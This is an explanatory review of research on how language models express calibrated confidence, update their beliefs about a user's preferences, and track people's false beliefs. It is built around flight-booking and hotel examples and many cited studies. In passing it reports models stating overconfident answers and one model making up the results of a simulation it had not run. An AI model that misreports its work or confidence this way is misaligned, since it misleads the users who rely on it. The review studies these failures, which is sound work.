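Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a confidence bias that doesn't depend on a question's difficulty. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test in 57 subjects, and showed each answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Six open models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The difference averaged 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings. OpenAI's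 GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. A model can reasonably be somewhat more confident in its own answer, since it usually picks the option it rates most probable. But the researchers presented all four options as the model's own answers, including ones it would not have picked, so the experiment probably exaggerates the error that the bias causes in normal use. As a simple remedy, they propose moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking how likely it is to be right.

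### What people do with confident wording

Most users see a model's confidence in phrases such as "it's definitely" or "I think it's", rather than as a probability. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to include such phrases in their answers to MMLU questions in five languages. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model they tested, 49% of strongly worded answers were wrong.

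They then showed bilingual volunteers hard geography questions, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. People chose to rely on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time, and 79% of the time in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but people gave the Japanese hedges less weight, so the extra hedging did not protect them from relying on it too much.

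Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate the chance that someone relies on a strongly worded but wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the estimate is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are rough because the error rate comes from exam questions, while the reliance rate comes from geography trivia in which participants saw no complete answers.

People may be harder to mislead about their own tastes, because they already know what they like. A user who reads "you'd definitely prefer the window" can object if that's wrong. They lose this protection if the assistant books the seat without telling them or recommends something they have never tried.

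### Agents with incomplete instructions

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching a shop and buying something. Matsnev tested five models as agents, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, on simulated shopping, household chores and everyday websites. In extra versions of the shopping and household tests, he removed details from half the tasks, for example by deleting "black" and "leather" from a shopping request.

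GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions exceeded its success rate on every test, with ECEs between 0.24 and 0.66. The other four models were also overconfident. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1 completed 32% of the standard shopping tasks, and its final confidence had an ECE of 0.48. Its confidence still separated successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.86. On the everyday websites, which were about as hard, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance.

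Matsnev suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already chosen. This would fit Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models place extra confidence in their own answers. Difficulty probably contributes too, since the hard-easy effect predicts the most overconfidence on hard tasks, such as those where agents fail two-thirds of the time.

An agent can't choose its next step from a low confidence score alone. It should keep searching if the right product is hard to find, but ask the user if the request leaves out the colour. Matsnev therefore had the agents rate both their confidence in the action and the incompleteness of the request at each step. The incompleteness score ran from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details), and the agent had to ask for clarification if it was 0.5 or higher.

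He scored their decisions with F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most incomplete requests and seldom about complete ones. Averaged over the five models, F1 was 0.46 on shopping and 0.68 on household chores, compared with 0.18 and 0.39 for agents that reported a single confidence number. GPT-5.1 barely improved on shopping, from 0.13 to 0.15.

The split may not explain all of the improvement, because the new prompt also told agents to be "meticulous" about open details and gave them a fixed rule for asking, while the old one said only that they should seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. The added work also slightly lowered average task success over all the tests, from 28.6% to 27.0%. The second number can help an agent notice that the colour is missing, but it isn't a probability, so the agent can't use it to judge how likely this customer is to want black.

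### Predicting what one person likes

Most of the evidence on calibration comes from factual questions and tasks with a fixed definition of success. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to subjective tasks, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, which covers Anthropic's recent Sonnet 5, excludes subjective advice from its test of factual accuracy. Developers can't use such results to estimate how large the error will be on preferences. At most, the results suggest that models will be overconfident, because tastes are hard to predict from a few facts about somebody and the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence on hard tasks.

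A few studies have directly measured models' confidence about real people's preferences. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave models a profile of a person and asked which of two responses that person had preferred, along with a certainty from 1 to 100. Their data included PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbot conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries. GPT-4 was right about 90% of the time when its certainty was high (with a cut-off at 80) and about 70% of the time otherwise. On an American opinion survey, the figures were 80% and 60%. The older GPT-3.5 gave high certainty scores on nearly every survey question and was right on 57% of them.

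GPT-4's certainty therefore helped indicate which of its predictions about individuals were right as early as 2024, the same year Handa and colleagues listed uncertainty among the weaknesses of language models. GPT-4 was highly certain in only 12% of the PRISM cases. This caution was appropriate because the profiles often didn't contain the answer. On a sample of 300 survey predictions, human judges who saw the same profiles were right 63% of the time and GPT-4 62%. But Dong and colleagues report accuracy above and below a cut-off, which tests whether more certain predictions are more accurate but doesn't give the calibration error.

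*General Decision Models* (2026) reports calibration errors on PRISM data for models designed to choose between options. Eight of them were right in 41% to 54% of 200 cases, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.10 to 0.18. With so few cases, small differences between the models mean little.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) provides looser evidence. A language model answered survey questions on behalf of individual crowd workers whenever the token probability of its answer exceeded 75%. It answered about half the questions this way, and those answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. That may be accurate enough for some surveys, but it doesn't establish that 75% confidence meant a 75% chance of matching the person's answer.

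*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurement. It uses data from RTL.lu, a Luxembourg news site where readers can like or dislike each other's comments. The researchers gave a model between 3 and 72 of a reader's past reactions and had it predict the next one, answering 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike. They used the token probabilities as the model's confidence. They tested two small open models from the Ministral 3 family on 13,759 reactions by 783 readers. For comparison, they used a formula that sets the probability of a like to the share of likes among the reader's past reactions.

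| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 66% | 63% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 49.1% | 0.165 | 66% | 65% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 0.200 | 75% | 72% |
| Ministral 3 3B, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.009 | 73% | 64% |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.006 | 78% | 66% |

Predictions of readers' reactions in the study by Schwager and colleagues.

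The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated. It was about 74% confident on average but right 54% of the time, and its confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong. It did worse than the formula, which doesn't use the comments. Predicting "like" every time would also have been more accurate, since 61% of reactions were likes.

The task was unusually hard for models of this size because three-quarters of the comments were in Luxembourgish and the models did not see the articles that the comments were about. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a newer commercial model, was right 68.7% of the time without special training. Schwager and colleagues could not measure its calibration because Google doesn't reveal the token probabilities, and they did not ask it to state its confidence as a number. The result is therefore good evidence that a small model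 can be badly overconfident about individuals, but weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

Further training on the reactions of 3,247 readers nearly eliminated the calibration error when the model was tested on 783 other readers. A model can therefore give well-calibrated predictions about people who were not in its training data, at least when they resemble those who were and face the same kind of choice.

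Before this training, the larger model became more accurate but less confident as it saw more of a reader's past reactions. It had started out far too confident, so the drop brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. After the training, its accuracy and confidence both rose as it saw more reactions.

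## How models revise their beliefs about a person's preferences

Schwager and colleagues' untrained model learned something from a reader's past reactions, but it is impossible to say how much it should have learned, because nobody knows the reader's true preferences. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing a user whose preferences they fix in advance. They can then calculate what each of the user's choices reveals and compare a model's progress with that.

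### Three kinds of traveller

Suppose a third of a booking assistant's customers care about price, a third about duration and a third about the number of stops. On each trip, a customer chooses from three flights. They have an 80% chance of picking the one that is best on the feature they care about, and a 10% chance of picking each of the other two.

On the first trip, one flight is the cheapest, another is the fastest and the third has the fewest stops. The traveller picks the cheapest. On the second trip, one flight is both the cheapest and the fastest, while another has the fewest stops. The traveller picks the cheap, fast one. After each choice, the assistant updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule.

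| The traveller cares about | At the start | Chance of making the first choice | After the first choice | Chance of making the second choice | After the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 33% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| Duration | 33% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| Stops | 33% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1% |

For the second choice, multiplying 80%, 10% and 10% by the chances in the next column gives 0.64, 0.08 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.73, gives the last column. A traveller who cares about price and one who cares about duration would each take the cheap, fast flight 80% of the time, so price remains eight times as probable as duration. Both become slightly more probable because stops has become less likely.

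An assistant that only counted how often the traveller took the cheapest flight would miss this. Taking the cheapest flight on both trips would be strong evidence, enough to justify 97% for price, if a different flight had been the fastest on the second trip. If the traveller had picked that faster flight instead, price and duration would have tied at 47%, and the assistant should have become less sure than it was after one choice.

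The assistant also has to use its beliefs to make recommendations. If a different flight is best on each of the three features next time, it should recommend the cheapest and expect to be right 71% of the time. It can fail because its probabilities are wrong, or because it doesn't recommend the flight that the correct probabilities favor.

### Five rounds of flights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) reports a larger version of this test. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. For each feature, a simulated user has a strong or weak preference for high values, a strong or weak preference for low values, or no preference. That allows 625 combinations, but the study has 624 users, presumably because a user with no preferences would have no favourite flight.

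In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. The users always choose the flight that suits them best. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it whether it was right. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

Because there are only 624 candidates, a program called the Bayesian Assistant can apply Bayes' rule to all of them exactly. It starts by treating every candidate as equally likely. It reached 58% after one round and 81% after five. It can't be expected to reach 100%, because five choices may still leave several candidates that predict different choices for the next flight.

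| | After round 1 | After round 5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% | 6 |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% | 8 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% | 23 |

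Accuracy on new sets of flights in the study by Qiu and colleagues.

Five of the eight models gained three points or less over the four rounds after the first. They had also learned less from the first choice than they could have. Llama 3 70B improved the most, but its score after five rounds only matched the Bayesian Assistant's score after one.

People found the task hard too. The researchers recruited 720 participants online to act as the assistant, 15 for each of 48 simulated users. The participants' accuracy rose from 39% to 47%, a bigger gain than most models made, but they finished below the three best models and 34 percentage points below the Bayesian Assistant.

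The Bayesian Assistant starts with one advantage, the correct assumption that users who like expensive flights are as common in this experiment as users who like cheap ones. The prompt specified only that the user had fixed preferences for the models to work out, and in real life it would be sensible to assume that a user prefers cheap flights. This could explain why the models started poorly, but not why most of them barely improved as they received more evidence.

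In their Google Research summary, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write that models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The evidence for this is mixed. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro about a user it knew nothing about, it leaned towards cheap, short and early flights. But Gemma 2 9B mostly answered that the user had no preference, except for a moderate liking for fewer stops. However, Gemma did worse for users whose tastes were further from these starting assumptions, whereas the Bayesian Assistant did about equally well for everyone.

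### Knowing a preference and using it

Qiu and colleagues tried several changes that might have helped Gemma 2 9B, which scored 37% in the main test. Telling it to think step by step raised its score to 39%. Describing the flights in numbers, so that a duration of 16 hours and 6 minutes became 0.9, lowered it to 36%. The version of the model before any training to follow instructions also scored 36%.

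Extending the conversation to 30 rounds left accuracy at 37%. This is the most informative of the failures, because a model that was learning slowly should have improved with more rounds. The step-by-step result is less informative, since it comes from one small 2024 model that was not trained to reason at length.

The researchers asked the models what they believed about a user, with questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" A program then picked the flight that best fitted the model's ratings. For Gemma, the program was right 48% of the time, against 37% when Gemma picked the flight itself. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 57% and 51%. Only the smallest Qwen model did better when it picked the flight itself, at 37% against 34% for the program.

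Most of these models therefore had information about the user that they didn't use when they recommended a flight. Gemma's recommendation matched the one its ratings implied only 46% of the time. People were no more consistent, at 42%, though the choices their ratings implied were slightly worse than the ones they made directly.

The researchers then put the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities into Gemma's prompt, in words, so that the model only had to apply them. Gemma still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. In the three-traveller example, the equivalent would be an assistant that is told the customer almost certainly cares about price and still often recommends the wrong flight.

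Larger models don't necessarily close this gap. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The models learned about four kinds of film viewer, whose tastes came from real ratings, and then saw a new viewer's ratings one at a time. The researchers hid the films' titles and genres, so the models had to work out the viewer's kind from the pattern of ratings alone. After each rating, the models gave probabilities for the viewer's kind and for how the viewer would rate another film.

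They scored the distance between these probabilities and an exact Bayesian calculation on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 100. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the average distance fell from 61 to 45 for the viewer's kind but rose from 28 to 53 for the film rating. Some distance was unavoidable because the exact calculation used more detailed information about each kind of viewer than the models received, but that doesn't explain why the largest model was better at identifying the viewer's kind and worse at forecasting the rating.

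A simpler test in the same study suggests one reason. The models saw a series of flips of a biased coin and predicted the next one. The small models often responded too weakly to the earlier flips and stayed too close to 50%, while the large ones often responded too strongly and went too far towards 0% or 100%.

### Learning from educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues improved the small models by training them on examples. They generated 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each of the 624 users, and trained three models to reproduce the assistant's side. In one version, which they call oracle teaching, the assistant already knows the user's preferences and recommends the correct flight every time. In the other, Bayesian teaching, the Bayesian Assistant makes the recommendations and is often wrong, especially in the early rounds.

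| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Educated guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Correct answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Educated guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
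| | Educated guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Final-round accuracy in the study by Qiu and colleagues. All the training used flights.

Models learn better from the Bayesian Assistant, which makes mistakes, than from an all-knowing assistant that is always right, because the correct answer often depends on something the conversation hasn't revealed. Before the user's first choice, for example, nothing indicates which flight they will like, yet the all-knowing assistant picks it anyway. A model trained to imitate that pick would need information it doesn't have. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses depend only on the evidence so far, so a model can learn from them what to conclude from that evidence.

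In principle, a model could learn the same thing from the correct answers as from the Bayesian guesses. If 88% of travellers with a certain history care about price, a model that sees enough of them will learn to guess that such travellers care about price. But each correct answer is a noisier example than the Bayesian guess, because the other 12% don't care about price. This noise may be part of the explanation, but Qiu and colleagues found no significant improvement from training on more conversations.

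The researchers tested two other explanations on Gemma. One was that any occasional mistakes help, because they stop a model from memorizing its training examples. The researchers had the all-knowing assistant recommend a random wrong flight 40% of the time, roughly as often as the Bayesian Assistant was wrong. Gemma then reached only 45%, so the mistakes have to be reasonable.

The other explanation was that Gemma had learned the Bayesian Assistant's correct assumption that all users are equally common. To test this, the researchers trained Gemma on guesses from assistants with wrong assumptions. Gemma still reached 71% when the assistant started with Gemma's assumptions and 66% when the assistant started with the opposite ones. The correct assumption therefore accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

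Bayesian teaching also made Gemma more sensitive to how much a choice reveals. A choice between two flights that differ only in price is direct evidence of the person's preference about price, while a choice between flights that differ in everything could have several explanations, as with the second trip in the traveller example. Before this training, Gemma responded to both kinds of choice the same way.

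Another experiment suggests that a model needs training in both forming a belief and acting on it. When the researchers trained Gemma only to state the Bayesian Assistant's best estimate of the user's preferences, a program using Gemma's ratings picked the right flight 79% of the time, but Gemma's own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training on both the estimates and the recommendations raised the accuracy of Gemma's recommendations to 78%, while the program's stayed at 79%, both close to the Bayesian Assistant's 81%.

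The improvement carried over to tasks the models had not trained on. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities as the features. The shopping task differs more because it uses descriptions of real products, and a simulated user might want a machine-washable shirt or a bed with a wooden frame. An exact Bayesian program would be hard to write for such open-ended preferences, so it is useful that models can learn the skill on flights and apply it to shopping. Models that trained directly on the shopping task still did better, at 81% to 84%.

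### When the user is a real person

Simulated users are unusually easy to learn from because they always follow their preferences. Qiu and colleagues therefore had 500 people rate their own preferences for flights and then choose a flight in each of five rounds. The models had to predict these choices.

The untrained models did well after a single round but didn't improve further. Most people have fairly predictable tastes, such as a preference for cheaper flights, so a model can do well by guessing what a typical traveller wants. The trained models improved from round to round, and Bayesian teaching again beat training on the correct answers, but it outperformed the untrained models in only some of the model families. The large gains with simulated users are therefore a poor guide to how much a real traveller would benefit.

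An assistant can start from a strong assumption if it revises that assumption as evidence comes in. In the three-traveller example, it could begin by giving price a probability of 90%. If the traveller then picked the fastest flight twice, when other flights were cheapest and had the fewest stops, price would fall to 22% and duration would rise to 77%. An assistant that never revises its assumption will serve most customers well but repeatedly fail the same minority.

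Every system, including the Bayesian Assistant, was much less accurate with real people than with simulated ones. People's choices didn't always fit the preferences they had stated in their ratings, perhaps because they were careless or because the ratings didn't capture what they wanted. Among people whose choices were fully consistent with their ratings, the model trained on educated guesses did much better than the untrained one.

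The models that had learned from the Bayesian Assistant also outperformed it with real people, and with simulated users who picked a flight that wasn't their favourite between 10% and 60% of the time. This is probably because the Bayesian Assistant's likelihood doesn't allow for mistakes. An exact calculation that allowed for them might well have done better.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

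A trained model could make good recommendations without anything like a belief about the user if it had found a shortcut that usually gives the same answer. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues investigated this in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* by examining the internal workings of Qiu and colleagues' models. The paper's main results are for Gemma 2 9B.

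The researchers first compared the models' fifth-round recommendations with the Bayesian Assistant's. The model trained on educated guesses agreed with the Assistant in 84% of cases, and the one trained on correct answers in 69%. The untrained model's agreement was close to chance. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, which is correct because Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order.

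When the model trained on educated guesses disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and only 17% to its last. For the model trained on correct answers, these figures were 48% and 26%. Both models disagreed with the assistant more often when the assistant had no clear first choice.

The model trained on correct answers gave the flight it chose an average probability of 72%, close to the other model's 74%. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, however, its final accuracy was 61%, compared with 76% for the other model. Training on correct answers may therefore have left it overconfident by about 11 points, though the confidence and accuracy figures come from studies that used different test cases.

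The researchers looked for beliefs using probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a particular quantity from a model's internal activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and these models had 42. Up to about layer 15, the probes couldn't recover the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities for the user's preferences. Between there and layer 25, the probabilities became readable in both trained models. The remaining error was 0.25 for the model trained on educated guesses and 0.40 for the one trained on correct answers. Treating every level of preference as equally likely would have given an error between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. The probes did little better than that in the untrained model.

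A probe can find information that the model never uses. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore tried to change the model's belief about a user's preferences to see whether its recommendation changed too. To make the model believe that a user liked high prices, for example, they averaged its activations over the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant was surest of this preference. They then mixed the average into the model's activations for a new user. A model that acts on its beliefs should change its recommendation when the new belief favors a different flight, and otherwise keep it.

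The model trained on educated guesses responded correctly in 77% of cases, weighting cases that called for a change and cases that didn't equally. The model trained on correct answers did so in 52%, close to chance. Mixing in random activations of the same size barely affected the recommendations of the model trained on educated guesses.

This is only partial evidence that the better model acts on its beliefs. The researchers had to alter eight layers and 33 positions in the text at once, because changing a single layer at a single position had no effect. The belief was still readable in the upper layers, but changing it there did nothing. They also chose the layers and positions based on what worked for the model trained on educated guesses, which may have put the other model at a disadvantage.

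The researchers then gave the beliefs they had read from each model to a program that picked the best flight. With beliefs from the model trained on educated guesses, the program agreed with the Bayesian Assistant in 86% of cases, while the model itself agreed in 84%. With beliefs from the model trained on correct answers, the program agreed in 78% of cases, while the model itself agreed in 69%. The model trained on correct answers therefore had worse beliefs and was worse at using them. The model trained on educated guesses makes nearly full use of its beliefs, so most of its remaining errors probably come from the beliefs themselves.

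### Models that reason before they answer

Qiu and colleagues had the resources to train only small models, and they leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help larger models or those trained to reason in writing. Reasoning models are now common, and they are better at combining evidence, at least on tasks that don't involve preferences.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a game with four buttons in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to name the odd one out. An ideal player would succeed in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the study averaged about 61%, and so did the best model, GPT-5 mini.

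The researchers compared each player's success with what perfect reasoning could have achieved from the same presses. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the shortfall by an average of 10.9 percentage points, and several models matched or beat people on this measure. Without extended reasoning, the button GPT-5 named after 15 rounds had, on average, a 52% chance of being right, given what the model had seen. With extended reasoning, the chance was 80%.

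*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports a similar improvement on a problem simple enough to solve exactly with a formula. Google's Gemma 4 31B identified the most probable hypothesis without reasoning but gave the wrong probabilities, and with reasoning it got them exactly right. On a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the problem correctly but made up the results of a simulation it had not run. Once it could run code, it ran the simulation correctly and got the right answer.

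Given these results, a current reasoning model would probably do better on the flight task than the models in Qiu and colleagues' study did. But that task was simple, with four features and preferences that stayed the same throughout. In the button game and the formula problem, fixed rules determine how likely each piece of evidence is, but there are no such rules for a real traveller's choices. Before a model can learn from someone's choice of a slower flight, it has to judge how likely a person who cares about price would be to make that choice, and whether something else might explain it.

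## How well models track what a person knows, believes and intends

Someone who picks a slower flight may not know that a faster one exists. People speak and choose according to what they believe, so an assistant that ignores what they know can easily misread what they want. Theory of mind, or working out what is in another person's mind, matters most when that person is wrong about something.

### The hotel near the old office

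Suppose a user writes, "Book me the same hotel, because it is near the office." The office has moved across town since their last visit, and the user hasn't heard. They are asking for the old hotel because they wrongly believe it is still near the office, but as far as the message shows, their underlying wish is to stay near work.

An assistant that follows the instruction will leave the user with a long commute. Booking a hotel beside the new office without telling the user may satisfy their wish, but they will arrive at a hotel they didn't ask for, and they may have liked the old one for other reasons, such as its breakfast. A good reply tells the user that the office has moved, offers a hotel near the new address and lets them decide. This requires the assistant to infer that the user doesn't know about the move and that their reason for wanting the old hotel no longer holds.

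The false belief also changes what the assistant should learn about the user. Suppose the user had picked the old hotel over one beside the new office without giving a reason. Suppose also that half of all travellers care about being near the office and pick the hotel they think is nearer 90% of the time, while the other half pick either hotel equally often. If the assistant interprets the choice using the office's true address, the probability that this user cares about distance falls from 50% to 17%. If it uses the address the user has in mind, the probability rises to 64%. The first result is wrong even if the assistant applies Bayes' rule correctly, because the likelihood assumes that the user knows the true address.

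### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists test theory of mind in children with short stories. In one, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is out, Ben moves them to a box. The psychologist then asks where Anna will look when she comes back. The right answer is the drawer, because she didn't see Ben move the keys. A child or a language model that tracks only where the keys are will say the box. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a classic study of this kind in 1983.

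The dispute over language models began in early 2023, when Michal Kosinski reported that recent models could solve such stories. His paper was published in 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. Within weeks of the first version, Tomer Ullman responded with *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks*. If the drawer and the box are both transparent, for example, Anna can see her keys as soon as she walks in, so she will go to the box. A model that has learned how these stories usually end, without working out what Anna can see, will still answer "the drawer".

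*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) describes the evidence since then as mixed. Models pass some standard story-based tests but remain unreliable when researchers change the details, ask what one character thinks another believes, or move the test into a dialogue.

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with people and noticed another way to get the right answer for the wrong reason. In a faux pas story, somebody says something hurtful without realising it, such as criticising a cake in front of the person who baked it. The test asks whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, such as who had baked the cake. The answer was no in every story, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get full marks. The researchers suspected that this explained the perfect score of Meta's LLaMA2-70B, so they wrote new stories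 in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that they did, or gave no hint either way. An assistant with the same bias would tell every user that the office had moved, including those who already knew.

FANToM, a test Kim and colleagues published in late 2023, uses small talk between several people. Somebody leaves halfway through and misses some news, and the model has to keep track of who knows what. Models did much worse than people. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a later rerun of part of the test, in which newer models had improved substantially but still did worse than people.

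Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) point out that much of the published work covers only a few commercial models. Their paper, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tests 41 open models.

### When the user is the one who is wrong

An assistant has to track the beliefs of its user as well as those of people like Anna. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions of 13 kinds. In one kind, the user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks the model whether the user believes it. The correct answer is yes even if the claim is false. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when the claim was true and 64.4% when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

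According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief belonged to somebody else, as in "Mary believes that", accuracy dropped by an average of 1.6% for the newer models and 15.5% for the older ones.

The newer models can therefore separate Mary's beliefs from the facts but often fail to do so for the user. They probably fail because they answer a different question, whether the claim is true, and not because they can't represent a false belief at all. This fits the researchers' observation that the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

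Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open models. In a sample of the models' written reasoning about false beliefs, responses that checked the claim were correct 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Adding an instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". An instruction to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. Most of the failure therefore came from misunderstanding the task, though about a fifth of the answers were still wrong when models were told not to check facts.

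The size of the problem depends heavily on wording. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower, and with "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher. The five largest models performed well when a user was up to 80% confident in a false claim, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points when the user was 100% confident.

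Nguyen and Salim also intervened inside the models, reducing the weight each model gave to the words of the claim while it answered. In Llama 3.1 8B this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, and the model remained almost as good at judging whether false claims were true. In the other nine models the effect was small, mixed or absent. The study covers only single messages and no commercial models, so it can't show how the leading assistants behave in a long conversation.

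Correcting a false claim is often the most helpful thing an assistant can do, and few users ask a chatbot what they themselves believe. But in the hotel case, the assistant needs to correct the user's belief and also keep track of it. The belief explains why the user wanted that hotel, so the assistant can use it to suggest another. If the assistant only reports that the office has moved, the user has to make a new request.

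### Planning with someone else's beliefs

A model may describe a person's beliefs correctly but not use them when it acts. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps on the same cases. It tested three Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-6.1 Sol.

In the scheduling task, five simulated people start by sharing their 16-slot calendars. Two of them then discover that an appointment they thought they could move is fixed. In one version of each story, they tell everybody. In the other, they tell only one colleague, so the remaining two people still believe the old calendars. The model reads the whole story and must reconstruct what each person believes about all 80 entries in the five calendars. In a separate request, it must propose the best timetable for five meetings that each person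 could make with what they know. A program checks that each proposed timetable fits the calendars as that person knows them and disrupts existing appointments as little as possible.

On 91 stories, Claude reconstructed all 455 sets of beliefs correctly, but only 309 of its 455 timetables (67.9%) were the best available. Qwen3.5-9B got only 66 sets of beliefs entirely right but still found the best timetable 227 times, since a timetable may depend on only a few of the 80 entries in a set.

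Much of Claude's apparent failure to use beliefs may be a failure at scheduling. On a matched set of 67 stories, the researchers supplied the correct beliefs in ordinary text, and 302 of Claude's 335 timetables fitted the calendars. Of these, 43 moved appointments at an unnecessary cost, a mistake a model can make even when it understands everyone's beliefs perfectly.

The task also seldom required models to consider what the person believed. In 466 of 485 cases, the best timetable for the real calendars was also optimal given what the person knew, so a good scheduler that ignored beliefs could have scored 96%. In the other 19 cases, the person's outdated information led to a different plan. Gemini got all 19 right, Qwen3.5-27B got 13, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each, and the two smaller Qwen models got none. These cases are the most like the hotel request, but they come from only six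 scheduling problems, which is too few to rank the models.

The second task takes place in a simulated house, where people have seen different rooms and must fetch objects. Claude was right about where the objects were 99% of the time, but right about where each person thought they were only 71% of the time. It was wrong about a person's belief more often when the person had learned nothing new (36%) than when they had learned something that changed their mind (8%). In the hotel example, the equivalent mistake would be to assume that the user already knew about the move. GPT-6.1 Sol showed the opposite pattern, with 4% wrong when the belief should have stayed the same and 16% wrong when it should have changed. Gemini was right about people's beliefs 99% of the time overall.

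The researchers also had each model direct the people until they had finished the job, with and without being told what everyone believed.

| Model | Household jobs, beliefs not supplied | Household jobs, beliefs supplied | Best timetable, beliefs not supplied | Best timetable, beliefs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.5% | 20.0% | 13% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.0% | 2.5% | 54% | 53% |
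| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0% | 75.0% | 89% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.0% | 92.5% | 69% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 92.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0% | 100.0% | 81% | 84% |

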